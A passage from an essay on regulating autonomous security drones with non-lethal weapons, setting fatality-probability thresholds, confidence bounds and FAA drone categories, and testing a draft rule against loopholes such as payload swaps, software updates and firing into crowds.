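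The argument was made for risks on the scale of a society, such as AI-enabled biological weapons, whereas a regulator can withdraw a drone fleet after a few deaths. But statistics give a separate reason for putting the burden of proof on the drone's maker. Suppose the regulator had to prove, with 95% confidence, that the illustrative drone exceeded one death per 100,000 deployments. The regulator would need four deaths in the first year, and would have only a 38% chance of seeing that many. After two years it would need six deaths and would have a 59% chance. A drone three times as dangerous as the limit could therefore easily stay on sale for two years for lack of evidence.

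One objection to a strict rule is that it could lead to more deaths by keeping out systems that would replace firearms. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this an "opportunity risk" of regulation. Suppose police shoot 100 people a year, of whom 30 die, and drones could stop all 100 just as reliably. At the illustrative rate of three deaths per 10,000 engagements, the drones would kill hardly anyone. A three-year delay would result in about 90 more deaths.

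If police launched the drone only when they would otherwise shoot, a different safety threshold would be justified, but the drone should still have to be shown to meet it. Its risk of killing someone would have to be below the 30% risk of death from being shot, and nine engagements without a death would be enough to show that with 95% confidence. Permission would have to be limited to that use, because the same result can't rule out a weapon that kills one person in ten. If police began using such a weapon on 1,000 people a year whom they would never have shot, it would kill about 100 of them. To check for this wider use, the regulator would need to compare the number of launches with the number of shootings in earlier years.

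A rule that compares upper confidence bounds on the death rate could answer another objection, that demanding evidence may reward makers who avoid collecting it. Suppose one company has recorded one death in 100,000 deployments, and a rival has recorded none in 1,000. The rival can advertise a perfect record, but its upper bound is about 3,000 deaths per million deployments, compared with 47 for the first company. The rule would favour the first company, which measured more, despite the death.

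The objection is right about loosely worded rules. A company can more easily meet a requirement for "minimal risk in normal use" if it has never measured the risk. It could also run ten trials and report only the best one. To prevent both, the regulator should put unmeasured systems in the strictest class and require companies to register each trial before it starts and publish every result.

### Adding the strength of the evidence

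Engineers commonly use risk matrices with only two inputs, the likelihood of a harm and its severity. In their work on autonomous weapons in armed conflict, Blanchard and colleagues add a third input, background knowledge. An assessor rates the knowledge behind each estimate as strong, medium or weak. The rating depends on how much relevant data there is, how sound the assumptions are, how well people understand the system, whether experts agree, and whether anyone has looked for surprises.

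Their illustrative matrix has five levels of severity and five equal bands of likelihood, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). Each combination gives a negligible, low, high or extreme risk. A death would presumably count as "serious" or "major" harm, the top two levels. The illustrative drone's likelihood of killing someone is in the bottom band, so its risk would be negligible or low. But when knowledge is weak, the risk can be equivalent to that of an event one band higher with strong knowledge. In that band, serious and major harms are both high risks. An unproved non-lethal drone could therefore be high risk while a proved one with the same estimated probability of killing someone was low risk.

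That seems the right way to treat the two drones, but the bands are far too wide for judging non-lethal systems. The lowest band runs from 0 to 0.2, so it would include both a drone that killed somebody in one out of six deployments and a drone that killed somebody in one out of a billion. Blanchard and colleagues don't present the matrix as final, and they mention continuous scales as an alternative. A regulator of non-lethal systems would need continuous scales, or bands that each covered a factor of ten.

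An upper confidence bound partly serves the same purpose as the knowledge rating, because it rises when there are few data. But it doesn't account for doubts about assumptions, such as the claim that 2% of head strikes kill. The knowledge rating could cover such doubts, although two assessors might well disagree about whether the knowledge was weak or medium. A regulator could reduce the disagreement by defining "weak" in advance, for instance by applying it to any safety case in which changing one untested assumption within its plausible range would push the bound over the limit.

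Blanchard and colleagues then compare the risk with what a community is prepared to accept. They use a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

*W* = (*I* × *W*₁) / (*C* × *W*₂)

Here *I* is how badly the weapon interferes with a principle, such as sparing civilians, and *C* is how important the weapon is for a competing aim, such as security. *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the general weights of the two principles. If the weights are equal, an interference of 4 and an importance of 2 give a ratio of 2, which favours protecting the principle and so a low tolerance for the weapon. If someone else swaps the two scores, the ratio falls to 0.5. Blanchard and colleagues decline to supply values, because no consensus exists, and leave the choice to an international forum. People can use the formula to see where they disagree, but the formula alone can't determine how to classify a drone.

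### Separating intended from unintended harm

In *Managing Inherent Risk*, Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026) approach the problem as car-safety engineers. In civilian engineering, less harm is always better, but a weapon that did no harm might be useless. They therefore separate unintended harm by the system, intended harm to the threat, and harm that the threat would do if nobody stopped it. For a missile battery that defends a city, the three harms would be debris falling on a street, the destruction of the incoming aircraft, and the damage from an aircraft that got through.

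Developers must reduce unintended harm to a tolerable level, as the makers of any civilian machine do. Military decisions and the law of war govern intended harm. Braun and colleagues judge the harm from the threat by comparing deploying the system with not deploying it.

They don't discuss non-lethal weapons, and their definitions fit such weapons poorly. They describe intended harm as harm to an object that poses a threat. Read literally, that would include the death of an intruder whom a sponge round knocked off a loading dock, so ordinary safety management wouldn't cover the death, even though the designers intended only a bruise. A rule for non-lethal systems should count every death as unintended harm, including the death of a real attacker.

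On that reading, an unproved security drone may cause an unknown amount of unintended harm, and its maker is responsible for showing that the amount is tolerable. A serious threat could still justify using the drone if not deploying it would be worse. Braun and colleagues see little or no justification for a defence system's risks when there is no external threat. At a warehouse where a locked gate already keeps out nearly everyone, the case for an unproved drone would be very weak.

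The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Braun and colleagues concede that the risk from a threat is extremely hard to calculate, since it depends on what other people will do. A maker could justify almost any drone by assuming a large enough threat. Second, the comparison may be open to "risk subsidy", in which a system reduces risk overall but behaves unacceptably in particular conditions. Braun and colleagues cite a warning about this, but argue that their comparison avoids it because it weighs benefit and damage within the same scenario. That argument is much less convincing for a fleet, where a life saved at one site can't make up for a visitor killed at another. The regulator should apply the limit on unintended harm first, and consider the threat only for systems that meet that limit or that replace firearms.

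### Categories for drones flown over people

The United States already has risk categories with measurable limits for small drones that fly over people. They concern accidents, not weapons, but they show how a category can depend on a test instead of a label. According to eCFR's *Operations Over Human Beings* (2021), the government's online copy of the regulations, these were the limits in June 2026:

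| Category | Main limit | Use over crowds in the open air |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weighs at most 0.55 pounds (250 grams), with everything attached | Sustained flight only if the drone broadcasts its identity |
| 2 | Injury less severe than from 11 foot-pounds (15 joules) transferred by a rigid object | The same as Category 1 |
| 3 | Injury less severe than from 25 foot-pounds (34 joules) transferred by a rigid object | Prohibited |
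| 4 | An airworthiness certificate that allows flight over people | The same as Category 1 |

Drones in the first three categories also must not have exposed rotating parts that would cut skin. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Part 108, a separate rule for flights beyond the pilot's sight, was still under federal review on 3 December 2026. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* describes it as a pathway that would complement, not replace, the existing rules.

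The energy figures come from standards for debris at rocket and missile ranges. In its original proposal, the FAA (2019) said that an impact within the Category 2 limit had a low probability of causing a serious injury and that one within the Category 3 limit had a low probability of killing, but it didn't say how low. An advisory committee had recommended a 1% chance of serious injury for Category 2 and at most 30% for Category 3. The FAA chose energy limits instead and admitted that "the probability of injury such thresholds would present is uncertain".

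The limits apply to the injury, not to the drone's kinetic energy, because a plastic drone bends and breaks when it hits somebody. The FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021) gives the example of a DJI Phantom 3, a common camera drone, which in one orientation could strike a person with 130 foot-pounds (176 joules) before it exceeded the Category 2 limit. Small changes in orientation made a large difference, so a single favourable test would prove little.

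Drone makers complained that the limits were too strict, while other commenters feared that the limits would not protect children and old people. The FAA replied that the 11 foot-pound figure averages the risk across different groups, which doesn't address the concern about children and old people. Europe's aviation regulator asked for a limit of 80 joules instead of 34. The FAA refused because the European class also has requirements for structure, navigation and radio links, which the American categories lack.

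Showing compliance takes two steps. First, someone gets the FAA to accept a "means of compliance", a method of test, analysis or inspection. Then the drone's maker, or a company that modifies the drone, submits a declaration that a particular model and range of serial numbers passed. The applicant also keeps records for the FAA to review (sUAS News, *FAA Over People*, 2024). The first Category 2 approval, in July 2024, went to a DJI drone that the company AVSS had fitted with a parachute, according to DRONELIFE (2024). The FAA recently accepted a method from the safety company ParaZero, in a version dated 4 February 2026.

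Once the FAA has accepted a declaration, the applicant must report defects to the FAA and the public. If a safety problem remains unresolved, the FAA can propose to withdraw its acceptance and give the applicant 30 days to respond. In an emergency, it can withdraw acceptance immediately.

These categories have clear limits, repeatable tests and a way to lose the classification. But they limit only how badly a drone may hurt somebody it hits, not how often it hits people. Several commenters objected, and the FAA replied that reliability is assessed through airworthiness certification, which Category 4 requires. That division makes sense for a camera drone, which should seldom hit anyone, but not for a weapon that is meant to hit people. The 30-gram projectile in the earlier example carries 54 joules, so a rigid one would exceed the Category 3 limit every time it hit somebody squarely. A regulator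 could apply these limits to a security drone falling on someone, but would need a fatality probability for its weapon.

### A draft rule

To classify a weapon by its fatality probability, a regulator has to state more than a number. A first draft for security drones might read:

| What the rule states | First draft |
|---|---|
| Default | An autonomous weapon counts as lethal until the regulator moves it to another class |
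| Unit | At least one unintended fatality per deployment, from launch to landing |
| Threshold | One in 100,000 |
| Confidence | 95%, by a method fixed before the tests |
| Operating conditions | Fenced industrial sites |
| Who checks | An assessor appointed by the regulator, who designs some of the tests |
| What voids the class | A change to the aircraft |
| After a death | The operator stops the fleet that day, and an independent investigator finds the cause |

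The threshold is a limit on tolerable risk. A maker that wants to claim its drone almost never kills should have to meet the stricter limit of one in ten million suggested earlier.

The FAA lets applicants declare their own compliance, but the draft requires an outside assessor. An argument that combines 1,500 staged engagements, a simulator and several assumptions about injuries is harder for another laboratory to reproduce than an impact test, which is fairly cheap to repeat.

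Under the draft, the regulator would recalculate the bound after a death rather than ban the drone permanently, because even a drone that met the limit would eventually kill somebody. If a fleet's first death came after 300,000 deployments, the bound from field use alone would rise to 16 deaths per million deployments, and the drone would lose its class. If it came after a million deployments, the bound would be only 4.7 per million, and the drone could return to service once the investigator had found the cause and the maker had dealt with it. A death should count unless the investigator rules out the drone as a cause, so that the company can't delay the decision by disputing the cause.

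The draft rule measures risk per deployment, so a maker could lower its drone's score by adding deployments that rarely lead to an engagement. Suppose it sends its drones on extra patrols of empty yards until only one deployment in 100 leads to an engagement, instead of one in ten. The illustrative drone's fatality probability would fall from 31 to 4 per million deployments, and it would pass, though anyone it fired at would be in as much danger as before. The rule therefore needs a second threshold, a fatality probability of one in 10,000 per engagement. The drone would fail this one because it kills three people in 10,000 engagements.

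### Three attempts to break it

If a customer replaces the drone's 30-gram round with a 60-gram round fired at the same speed, the energy doubles to 108 joules. Under the first draft, the drone would keep its class because the aircraft hasn't changed. The regulator could close this gap by classifying the aircraft, payload and software together, and voiding the class if any of them is changed, no matter who changes it. The drone regulations offer a precedent, since the Category 1 weight limit includes everything attached to the aircraft. For Categories 2 and 3, the operating instructions must also list the modifications that are safe to make.

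The American rules are a weaker precedent for drones with several modes. They let one drone qualify for more than one category if the pilot can't switch between them by accident, but they allow deliberate switches. That would be too lenient for a weapon whose owner can load a harder round in a minute. The revised rule should classify a system by the most dangerous payload it can fire, unless the launcher physically blocks any payload the assessor hasn't tested.

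The first draft doesn't mention software, so the maker could replace the whole targeting network in an update and keep the system's risk class. Voiding the class after every update would be just as bad, because it would discourage repairs.

A better rule would separate the software by function. If the maker changed the small monitor that can block a shot, the class would lapse until the assessor had checked the proof again. If the maker changed the targeting network, it would have to repeat a fixed set of tests before release. Suppose the safety case allows a head strike in 0.2% of engagements. In 500 staged engagements, a drone at that limit would cause one head strike on average. If five or more head strikes meant the update failed, the tests would catch a tenfold increase in the rate about 97% of the time and reject a drone still at the limit only 0.4% of the time.

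The same test would catch a threefold increase only 18% of the time. To catch one about 93% of the time, the maker would need around 2,500 staged engagements and a limit of nine head strikes. If those tests would take too long for an urgent security fix, the operator could install the fix at once and keep the launcher locked until the tests were complete.

If police borrowed the drone for a demonstration in a city square, they would be using it outside its operating conditions, and it would count as lethal there. But if 500 striking workers gathered inside a factory's fence, the drone would still be at a fenced industrial site, so the first draft would let it fire at them.

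The threshold would not prevent this either. Suppose firing near crowds causes a crush in one deployment out of a million, and each crush kills 100 people. The crushes add only one in a million to the fatality probability, because the rule counts each as a single fatal deployment. But they add an average of 100 deaths per million deployments, ten times as many as the limit would allow if each fatal deployment killed one person.

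The rule therefore needs to limit the average number of deaths as well as the probability of at least one death. It should also define the operating conditions in terms of the people present rather than the fence. For example, it could require the launcher to lock whenever more than ten people are within 50 metres. Category 3 of the drone rules has a simpler version, a ban on flying over open-air assemblies.

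A camera may undercount people in a crowd because they stand close together. The assessor would have to test the counting on dense groups, and the launcher should also lock whenever the count is uncertain. If the operator can override the lock, the assessor has to treat the drone as one that can fire into a crowd.
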